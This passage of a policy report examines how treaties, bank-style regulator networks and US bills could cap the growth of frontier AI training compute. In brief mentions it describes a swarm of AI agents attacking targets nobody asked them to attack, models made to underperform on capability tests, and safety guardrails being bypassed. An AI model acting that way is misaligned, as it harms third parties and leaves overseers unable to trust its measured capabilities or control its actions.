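A deadlock would also be more dangerous under a growth allowance. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the prohibition stays in place if the two governments disagree. Under a growth allowance, the ceiling would keep rising, and an emergency cut would expire after 30 days if the government that preferred faster growth withheld its approval.

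The draft's inspections have a similar weakness. A country can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having the United States and China run their own verification efforts, with full access to everything the technical body learns.

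### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would have to know where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether a developer has declared the right compute total for a training run.

New chips are the easiest to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could stop production at any plant that refused.

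Chips that developers already own are harder to find. Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. A data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has a cooling plant large enough for satellites to spot reliably. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government were actively hiding it.

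How much this matters depends on the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. One can use that estimate to calculate how many chips a cheat would need to reach a given ceiling within nine months, about the longest Epoch AI expects training runs to get.

| Ceiling | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in nine months | Chance of finding a hidden site of that size |
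|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the November 2025 draft | about 43 | Very low |
| 10^27 FLOP, an illustrative baseline | about 43,000 | Good, unless a government is hiding it |
| 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP, the same baseline after five years of doubling | about 1.4 million | High |

The last figure exceeds the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for today. A growth allowance that starts near the frontier is therefore much easier to police than a near-ban, and each increase in the ceiling makes a secret breach harder to hide. However, newer chips do the same work with less power, and a developer might split a run between several small sites, both of which could make a breach easier to hide. The 10-megawatt figure also rests on a single open-source analysis. The comparison covers only breaches of the ceiling, and a hidden run below it could still be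 dangerous if algorithms had improved enough.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. The nuclear comparison is least helpful here. An inspector can weigh uranium long after a plant has enriched it, but a finished calculation leaves no material to measure, so inspectors have to watch continuously or rely on records that nobody can alter. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the nuclear agency uses for their suitability for AI. Some clearly carry over. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and Scher and colleagues would put tamper-proof cameras in data centres too. They would also meter power and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared job to see whether the results match.

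According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it goes to training. Mechanisms built into the chips would take a few years to develop and spread. The most optimistic experts think mechanisms that could satisfy rival governments would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think they are impossible. Scher and colleagues regard two to five years as the most relevant estimate. Until then, they would give inspectors continuous physical access and require data centres to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

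The board also describes a simpler first step. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the company supplying the compute would check for that notification before granting access. But some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no separate supplier would make this check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same problem with copying anti-money-laundering rules. Those rules work through banks, but compute on a developer's own premises may not pass through any intermediary.

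Developers and governments will also resist inspections that could expose secrets. Belfield writes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. A compute agency starting from nothing in 2027 would be of little use if it took that long.

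### Which mandate would governments accept?

Governments would give up much less if an international agency only inspected compliance. They would let foreign inspectors check their data centres but would still set the rate themselves. The history of nuclear controls suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, with no country able to veto penalties for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had far narrower powers and could send inspectors only where governments had agreed to receive them.

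An agency that only inspects may also find it easier to stay neutral. If the same officials measured compute and chose the growth factor, a government that disliked the factor would have a reason to dispute the measurements or withhold data. Giving the two tasks to separate departments within one agency would reduce this problem, though the director would still be responsible for both tasks.

The case for letting the agency set the rate rests on speed and expertise. AI can change a good deal while two governments negotiate, and an agency that sees the results of every large training run would know more than either of them. It could lower the growth factor after an alarming test without reopening the treaty. But it would need a standard for deciding when to do so, and when to let growth speed up again. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear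 which conditions should lead governments to relax a limit. Without an agreed standard, the United States and China would have to trust the judgement of a handful of officials on a matter that both regard as vital to their security, and neither has any obvious reason to agree to that.

The two mandates partly overlap, because inspectors have to decide what compute to count. Suppose a treaty fixes the growth factor at 1.58 but lets the agency write the counting rules, and the agency excludes compute used after pre-training. If that compute makes up 30% of a typical run, the exclusion raises the real ceiling by about 43%, equal to more than nine months of permitted growth. Governments that want an agency that only inspects would have to write the counting rules into the treaty and renegotiate them whenever training methods changed. It would be more practical to let the agency update the rules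 and give governments a right to object.

The agency could likewise recommend a growth factor, which governments could reject. If the recommendation took effect unless a government objected by a deadline, a procedure known as tacit acceptance, the agency would have more influence than the Basel Committee has over banking rules. A government that wanted to keep the old rate would have to oppose the agency's advice openly and could not block it by failing to reply.

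Much would depend on who could reject the agency's recommendations. ICAO's rule, under which a majority of members can disapprove a standard, would let countries that train no frontier models decide. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept that. A veto for each of them is more realistic, but either government could then block any change to the existing rate, just as it could without an agency.

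The treaty could change that by setting a lower rate that applies whenever the two governments fail to agree. The government that wanted faster growth would then need the other's consent, and the agency's recommendation would be a natural number to settle on. The faster-growing country would be hard to persuade to sign such a treaty, though it might accept a modest reduction more readily than a complete stop.

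On present evidence, the broadest mandate both governments might accept is for the agency to inspect, update the counting rules, recommend a rate and perhaps impose short emergency cuts. Inspections could begin before anyone had agreed on a growth factor, since negotiators will need a trustworthy figure for each country's largest training run to set the baseline.

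## Could national regulators coordinate on a rate without a treaty?

National regulators could agree on a growth factor, and each could then impose it under its own country's law. This would not require parliaments to ratify a treaty or give a foreign body power over any government. Bank supervisors have worked this way for half a century through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and its record shows how well regulators keep to a common number without a treaty.

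### How bank supervisors agreed on 8%

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of a West German bank, Bankhaus Herstatt, disrupted currency markets. The committee now consists of 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force.

To make a new standard, the committee publishes a draft and normally takes comments for 90 days. Members then decide by consensus, and a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses the major decisions. Each member writes the standard into its national rules by an agreed date. Standards are minimums, so a member can be stricter. Officials from other countries later review each member's rules, and the committee publishes a report on how closely those rules match the standard.

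In 1988 the committee set its best-known number, requiring banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and after the Latin American debt crisis supervisors worried that large international banks had too little of it. But a country that demanded more capital on its own would put its banks at a disadvantage, much as a country that limited training compute on its own would hold back its developers. American regulators and the Bank of England broke the deadlock in January 1987 by announcing a joint standard. Other countries feared that their banks might be shut out of New York and London if they did not meet it. The committee published a draft that December and the final accord in July 1988, giving banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

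The risk weights were crude. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value, and a rich country's government bond at zero. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans and $4 million for the same amount of mortgages.

To agree on a minimum capital ratio, the regulators who negotiated the Basel Accord had to compromise on what counted as capital. Japanese banks owned a lot of shares in other companies, and the accord let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. When the Japanese stock market collapsed in the 1990s, much of that capital disappeared. Regulators negotiating a growth factor could make similar concessions in the rules for counting compute, where outsiders would be less likely to notice them.

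### What the 8% ratio achieved

About 100 countries had adopted the accord by 1999, many more than belonged to the committee. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 papers on the accord's effects. It found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, with the largest rises in countries that had started near or below 8%. The review could not tell how much of this the accord had caused, because investors were also pressing weak banks to raise capital. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behavior in the Early 1990s* (Van Roy, 2008) compared six countries and found that weak banks raised their ratios faster than strong ones only in the United States. The accord probably did some good, but the evidence for this is weaker than its wide adoption suggests.

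Banks also learned to get around the capital rules. They had to hold as much capital against a loan to a very safe company as against a loan to a risky one, so they had a reason to keep the risky loans and sell the safe ones. Many did this through securitisation, which turns loans into securities that other investors can buy, though avoiding the rules was only one of their motives. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of these securities outstanding, not counting mortgages. That was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average.

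In 2004 the committee tried to close the gap with its second accord, Basel II, which let large banks estimate risk with their own models. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the result in Germany, where banks moved their loans to the new system in stages from 2007. Two banks lending to the same company might therefore both estimate its chance of default, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank needed. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

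A compute limit would have the same weakness if developers calculated any part of it themselves. Suppose the rule counts a more efficient algorithm as extra compute, as Nardo's target does for major advances. A developer could then train a larger model by estimating a smaller efficiency gain, so its estimates would probably be low. A plain count of operations is a worse measure of what a model can do, but inspectors can check it.

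The 2008 financial crisis exposed a bigger problem. According to the Basel Committee's own history, banks entered the crisis with too much borrowing and too little cash to survive a sudden loss of funding, and the 8% ratio did not measure whether they had enough cash. In June 2007, for example, British regulators approved the risk models of the mortgage lender Northern Rock, which lowered its capital requirement. In July it announced a dividend increase of about 30%. By mid-September its customers were queuing outside branches to withdraw their savings.

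Many investors stopped believing banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the crisis. The third accord, Basel III, therefore added requirements for cash reserves, a simple limit on borrowing that ignores risk weights, and a floor under the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models. Supervisors added the simple limit after spending twenty years refining the risk-weighted measure. A network of compute regulators could use both kinds of measure from the start, with a ceiling on raw FLOP as a backstop to any limit that adjusts for better algorithms.

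### Nine years to adopt Basel III

The Basel Committee published most of the final Basel III standards in December 2017, and members were supposed to apply them from January 1, 2023. By the end of September 2025, according to the committee, the new credit risk rules were in force in about 80% of member jurisdictions, but the market risk rules in only about 40%. Only about a third had all the revised standards in force, and Turkey and India had none fully in force (*Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*). In March 2026, the governors and supervisors who oversee the committee said about 75% of jurisdictions had implemented the standards or were about to, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

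The United States is among the stragglers. In 2023, its regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% at the large banks they covered, and in 2024 they suggested a milder version, with a 9% increase for the very largest banks (both figures from EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). They adopted neither. In March 2026, they replaced the 2023 version with new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026), which gave banks no deadline for complying (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On December 1, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

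The American delay also slowed other regulators. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version by a year, to January 2027, to see what the United States would do. The European Union postponed its market risk rules for similar reasons. No regulator wanted its banks to bear costs that American banks had avoided. A compute network would depend on the United States even more, because most of the world's new AI compute goes there.

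If the Federal Reserve votes in December, the United States will have taken nine years to adopt the standards. At the present growth rate, the largest training run would grow about two-million-fold in that time. A growth factor is much simpler than Basel III, so regulators could probably adopt one faster. Regulators took only seven months to get from a draft of the 1988 accord to agreement, although banks then had more than four years to comply. However, the committee has since added other requirements but left the minimum for total capital at 8%, so its record provides little evidence on whether regulators could keep agreeing on a number that needs frequent revision.

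Peer review has had some effect. The committee reports that many countries brought their rules closer to the standards during its reviews between 2012 and 2016. But in 2014 reviewers graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted some derivatives from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption for years and faced no penalty. According to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*, some jurisdictions complained that the reviews were too mechanical, and reviewers found that parts of the standards were ambiguous.

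The committee expects to finish its current reviews in 2030, seven years after the standards were due to take effect. Reviewers of a compute limit would need to work faster, comparing at least once a year how countries counted their largest training runs, before anyone raised the limit again.

### The network of AI institutes

The nearest thing to a Basel Committee for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South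 Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and neither are Taiwan, despite its chip industry, or the Gulf states, which are building some very large data centres.

The network works on testing. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, it presented its first best-practice guide, which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. The guide does not limit what developers may train. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, announced in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Basel members, by contrast, promise to serve global financial stability "and not solely national interests", though they also bargain for their own countries, as the treatment of Japanese banks' shares shows.

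The larger difference is legal power. Basel Committee representatives should be senior enough to commit their institutions, most of which already regulate banks. The head of a typical AI institute could not promise to hold training compute to a growth factor, because the institute tests models with the developers' cooperation and has no authority to forbid a training run. Each institute would need new powers from its legislature, and the powers needed would differ from one institute to another.

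| Member | Existing powers | What the legislature would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements | Authority for a regulator to cap training compute and change the cap |
| European Union | The AI Office can demand information and fine developers; the European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold for extra duties | An amendment to the AI Act that allows a ceiling as well as a threshold |
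| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers | A regulator that can demand compute records and stop a run |
| South Korea | The government sets by decree the amount of compute that triggers safety duties | Permission for the decree to prohibit larger runs |
| Japan | The 2025 AI law has no penalties | A binding limit with penalties |

The European Union and South Korea are closest to having the necessary powers, because both can already change a compute threshold without passing a new law. But few of the largest training runs take place there. The United States matters most and is furthest from having these powers, although bills in Congress would create a regulator with power over frontier models. Legislatures would also have to let regulators adopt each new growth factor without a new law, or every revision could take as long as the first agreement.

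Most of the developers near the frontier are American or Chinese, so an agreement among the network's members would largely be an American limit that nine other members helped to enforce. Their help would still be useful because it would stop developers from escaping the limit by training abroad. A compute network could copy a mechanism from Basel III, which lets a regulator worried about a credit boom make banks hold up to 2.5% more capital against loans in its country. The other members apply the same requirement to their own banks' loans there. Similarly, a developer training abroad could have to obey the lower of its home country's ceiling and that of the country with the data centre.

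### Would access to chips or markets reward compliance?

Banks have strong commercial reasons to meet Basel standards. They borrow from one another across borders, and many want branches in New York or London. Since 1991, American law has generally barred the Federal Reserve from letting a foreign bank open a branch unless the bank's home regulators properly supervise the whole bank. Investors also punish weak banks, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a common ratio made this easier by letting investors compare banks in different countries.

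A bank's lenders want it to hold enough capital because they lose money if it fails. An AI developer's customers and investors would instead push it to break the compute limit, because someone who pays for an AI model gets a better product that way and bears only a tiny part of any danger. Governments would therefore have to create an incentive to comply that banks get partly from the market.

Access to chips is the most obvious reward for adopting the common growth factor. The United States could approve exports only to countries whose regulators had adopted it, much as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would. A partial precedent is the rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups and gave close allies the easiest access to AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Countries would be reluctant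 to limit their developers in return for access that the next president might withdraw.

The supply of chips also gives other countries little leverage over the United States. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make essential machines and components, so their governments could in theory block supplies to American developers that exceeded the limit. But all four depend on the United States for their security and would be very unlikely to try. Cloud services give other countries little leverage either, because American companies run the largest ones and the leading American developers have access to huge data centres at home. The American cloud companies could, however, turn away foreign customers whose countries had not adopted the limit.

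Regulators could put more pressure on American companies by restricting their access to customers. The European Union could ban the sale of any model trained above the limit, wherever it was trained, since its AI Act already covers foreign developers that sell in Europe. Some developers might leave the European market in response. Meta withheld one of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, saying that European regulation was unpredictable. The American government might also retaliate with tariffs. A ban on sales would not cover a model that a developer kept for its own research, which may be the most dangerous use of a model above the limit.

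These incentives could bring smaller countries into an arrangement the United States had already chosen, but they are too weak to make the United States join one.

### If China stays outside

The threat of losing access to chips would have little effect on China, because American export controls already deny it the best ones. Offering to sell China those chips in return for compliance would be a stronger incentive, but it would also help Chinese developers catch up, which American governments have spent years trying to prevent. Excluding those developers from foreign markets would not achieve much either, because many of China's best models have open weights that anyone can download without a sale.

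A network without China could still slow the frontier for a while. At the growth rates in the earlier treaty example, 1.58 for the leader and 2.5 for the follower, China would close a tenfold American lead in about five years. The members would probably abandon the limit before then. They could agree in advance to raise the limit if China came too close, but they would need reliable estimates of Chinese training runs, which China would have no obligation to provide.

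China can take part in this kind of arrangement, as it already does in banking. It joined the Basel Committee in 2009, and the committee plans to publish its next reviews of China and the United States in the same quarter of 2027. But political conflict can still interrupt cooperation. The committee has not updated its information on Russia since September 2021, a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

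China also has a possible counterpart to the AI institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese research organisations launched in 2025. It could not commit the Chinese government to a growth factor, but it could discuss how to count training compute. Bank supervisors worked on a common way to measure capital before they settled on 8%. The AI institutes could start on a counting standard without waiting for new laws, and China could adopt that standard without joining the network.

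## Could one country's regulator set the rate at home?

A single government could set a growth factor for its own developers without waiting for other governments. The United States is the obvious candidate because it hosts most of the leading developers and most of the data centres they use.

A domestic regulator would have powers that an international body would struggle to get. It could order a developer to hand over its training records, which would give a much better baseline than outside estimates. It could fine a company for exceeding the ceiling, or ask a judge to stop a training run. Developers could take the regulator to court if it overstepped its authority. The law could also cover American companies wherever they trained, so they could not avoid the ceiling by renting a data centre abroad.

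The United States has already tried a much weaker rule. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to order the Commerce Department to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order did not limit training compute, and President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. A later president could revoke a growth allowance just as quickly if it rested on an executive order, so a lasting one needs an act of Congress.

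### The SAFE AI Act

One proposal in Congress would allow a limit on growth. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. They released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill will include civil penalties, emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and due process for the companies. Beyer said the sponsors still wanted comments, so the wording may change before they introduce the bill.

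According to Hashim and colleagues, an important clause would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies "specify" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to frontier development, and then keep to them. Training compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could use the clause to impose a growth allowance, and it could also limit capabilities directly. Another provision would let it require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the two together would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

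The word "specify" leaves some doubt about who would choose the growth factor. Each company might propose its own, and CAISI would hold the company to it. Or CAISI might dictate the factor and have the company write it into its safety plan. Under the first reading, five developers could have five different rates, and the most cautious would fall behind. A common ceiling requires the second reading. The sponsors could remove the doubt by having CAISI set one figure for everyone.

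General administrative law would supply much of the procedure unless the act replaced it. An agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments and answer the main objections. A company can then ask a federal court to overturn the rule as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a judge rather than the agency would ultimately decide whether "inputs" covers training compute. Congress could settle that by naming compute in the act. Courts may also expect the act to say plainly that Congress meant to delegate so large a power.

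Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but nobody could use the act to slow the growth of training compute in general until the rest of it applied. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the act's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid because CAISI, which now tests models by agreement with developers, would have to hire inspectors and write rules that companies might fight at every stage.

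The wait could also distort the baseline. If the baseline were the largest training run on the day the limit began, developers would have an incentive to train as large as they could before then. On the present trend, the largest run grows about elevenfold in 18 months, which equals more than five years of permitted growth at a factor of 1.58 a year. Congress could prevent this by measuring the baseline at a date that has already passed, such as the day the sponsors published their draft.

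### The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to address pacing directly, and they mention no limit on growth in the other two.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
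| What developers must satisfy | Federal safety standards, before internal or external use | A licensing process, before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on growth | CAISI could require one | None described | None described |

A licence to release a model is a poor substitute for a growth allowance. A developer applies for the licence after it has already trained the model, and if the licence covers only release, the developer can keep using the model for its own research without one. A regulator that often refused licences to very large models would discourage developers from paying to train them. But a developer planning a run would have to guess what the regulator might accept, whereas with a ceiling in FLOP it would know the limit in advance.

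None of the three bills is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. The bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

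Trump's position is unclear. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), his executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary security assessments and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before deployment. Yet Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Even if the administration is willing to hold back particular models, it may refuse a law that slows every developer.

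### Amodei's waiting period

Some of the pressure for a limit comes from the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a three-step plan. First, companies would admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step would need government help because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

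Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. The law would also govern the overall pace of frontier development and set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Under the speed limit, companies would have to wait between finishing a new model and using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, compared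 with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

A waiting period makes researchers work with models that are two or three months out of date, but it does not restrict the size of a training run. The delay hinders them little while models improve slowly, but a great deal if AI starts producing much better AI within weeks. The rule would therefore have the most effect in the situation that worries Amodei most, and nobody would have to predict when that situation will arrive.

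Congress could write the length of the wait into the law, which would make it hard to shorten but also hard to lengthen. Or it could set a range of 60 to 90 days and let a regulator such as CAISI choose within it. The regulator would also have to define what counts as a new model, since a developer could otherwise avoid the wait by calling each improvement an update.

Amodei wants federal law to mainly set minimum standards, so that states could go further in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts Amodei's larger claim that careful development can make the risks very small.

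Anthropic's own bill had been much less ambitious. In October *Politico* published a draft that the company was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to block than it is now. The November principles are tougher, but they are only an outline, and Anthropic has not yet had to defend the legal text of a speed limit that would cost it money.

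### Limiting what companies do with their compute

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals would let the United States slow its developers without capping any single training run. They begin with a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models (inference) for outside customers. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready for something more flexible.

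The next step would divide each company's compute by purpose. At least 70% would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results the company publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would still earn revenue. Auditors inside the companies would check where the compute went.

The customer share has a loophole. A developer could sell compute to a friendly company, have it generate training data, and buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on data from their customers.

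The safety share is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Requiring publication is meant to solve this. A company that used its safety compute to find a better training method would fund the work alone and then have to give the method to its competitors. But a company might keep its best models and code out of safety research for fear of leaks, which would make the research less useful. The group would begin with a share of about 5%, let auditors approve some secrecy, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement worked. It assumes that some of the safety work would still help capabilities, about as much as spending another 5% of the company's compute on them would.

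Fixed shares, unlike a growth allowance, lower the level of capability research but do not limit how fast it grows afterwards. Suppose a developer now uses half its compute for capability research and the law cuts that to 5%. On the present trend, the developer would make up for the tenfold cut in about 17 months, and its capability research would then keep growing as fast as its total compute. If total compute quadruples every year, a government that wants capability research only to double has to halve the permitted share every year, first to 2.5%, then to 1.25%.

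The AI Futures Project wants the government to adjust the shares. It suggests measuring how fast capabilities are improving, perhaps with an index that combines many tests, and tightening the shares if progress is too fast. The agency that did this would be setting the rate, even if it never named a growth factor. It would also have to watch for companies that made their models underperform on the tests.

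Alternatively, the government could let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a stricter version of Amodei's waiting period. The group expects this rule to allow faster progress than compute shares while models are weaker, and slower progress once they are stronger. The group considers delay more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research, but compute shares cause most of their delay early. A growth allowance with a constant factor would have a similar weakness unless the rate-setter lowered the factor as models became more dangerous.

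### Could a government use the limit against one company?

In principle, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly, with independent assessors estimating the danger from each company's work. A company could then move faster if it found a safer way to build AI. But the group warns that this system would be easier to abuse than compute shares.

It argues that outsiders can check compliance with a compute rule more easily than they can check a judgement about a model's danger. A government that disliked a company could pressure assessors to call that company's models too dangerous, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. A compute rule applies the same numerical limit to every frontier company. A government could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare the company's records with the rule and show that the company had broken it.

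In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The department may have had good grounds, but it acted by letter against one developer, and outsiders had no general rule for judging whether it would have treated a rival the same way.

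Compute rules can also favour some developers over others. A developer with millions of paying customers could easily meet a 70% customer share, but a new company with no product could not. A growth allowance measured from each company's baseline would favour whoever was ahead on the starting date. Officials could also help a favoured developer by granting it an exemption for safety or military work. The hardest rule to manipulate would be the same FLOP ceiling for every developer, with few exemptions and published reasons for each.

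The clause in the SAFE draft would let CAISI either set a common limit on inputs or impose bounds on one company's capabilities based largely on CAISI's own assessment. If Congress worries about favouritism, it could require the same compute ceiling for all companies and keep company-specific orders for emergencies.

### The president's control over the regulator

All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss for any reason. In June 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Biden administration's "AI Safety Institute" CAISI and gave it a new mission that put more weight on American competitiveness. He did not need Congress's permission because Congress had never written the institute into law.

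A law would give CAISI more protection. If CAISI had set a growth factor by formal rule, a president who wanted a higher one would need CAISI to repeat the procedure and give reasons that could survive in court. That could take a year or more.

But the president could get much the same result by not enforcing the limit. Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act on a violation, under a principle the Supreme Court set out in 1985. Congress could partly guard against this by letting states or private groups sue a developer that exceeded the limit, as American environmental laws often do. State limits would also help. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so California, home to several of the leading developers, could keep a limit in force after the federal government stopped enforcing its own.

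Congress could also try to create an independent commission whose members the president could dismiss only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission in Humphrey's Executor (1935), but it has since narrowed that exception to the president's removal power. In Seila Law (2020), it ruled that Congress could not give the same protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The president could therefore dismiss a single official in charge of compute limits at will.

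Commissions with several members have also become less secure. In 2025 the Court let Trump remove members of two federal employment boards, and then Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, while their lawsuits continued. That December it heard the administration's argument for overruling the 1935 decision. A compute commission would be unlikely to qualify for whatever protection the Slaughter case leaves, because it would write binding rules and punish companies that broke them. The Court has treated the Federal Reserve as a special case, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots in the country's first central banks, but a new AI regulator would not have that history.

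Presidential control has some advantages. Whoever sets the American rate needs to know how fast China is advancing, and the best information probably comes from the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department runs the export controls on chips, which affect how long a domestic limit can last. And a president who gets the rate badly wrong has to answer for it politically, unlike a commissioner with a fixed term. But a president may want the economic benefits of fast AI growth before the next election, while much of the danger comes later.

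A growth factor written into the statute would be better protected from the president than one chosen by any agency, but Congress would have to pass a new law to change it.

### How long would the American lead last?

A domestic limit would probably last only while the United States stayed ahead of China. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months, or about a year if American development stopped, which leaves only a little room to slow down.

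Suppose the American lead over China comes entirely from training compute, and the largest runs have been growing fivefold a year. A lead of four to eight months then means that the largest American run uses about 1.7 to 2.9 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one.

| American growth factor | Time for China to catch up if its compute grows 5-fold a year | Time if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
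|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 6 to 11 months | 14 to 28 months |
| 2 | 7 to 14 months | 29 to 58 months |

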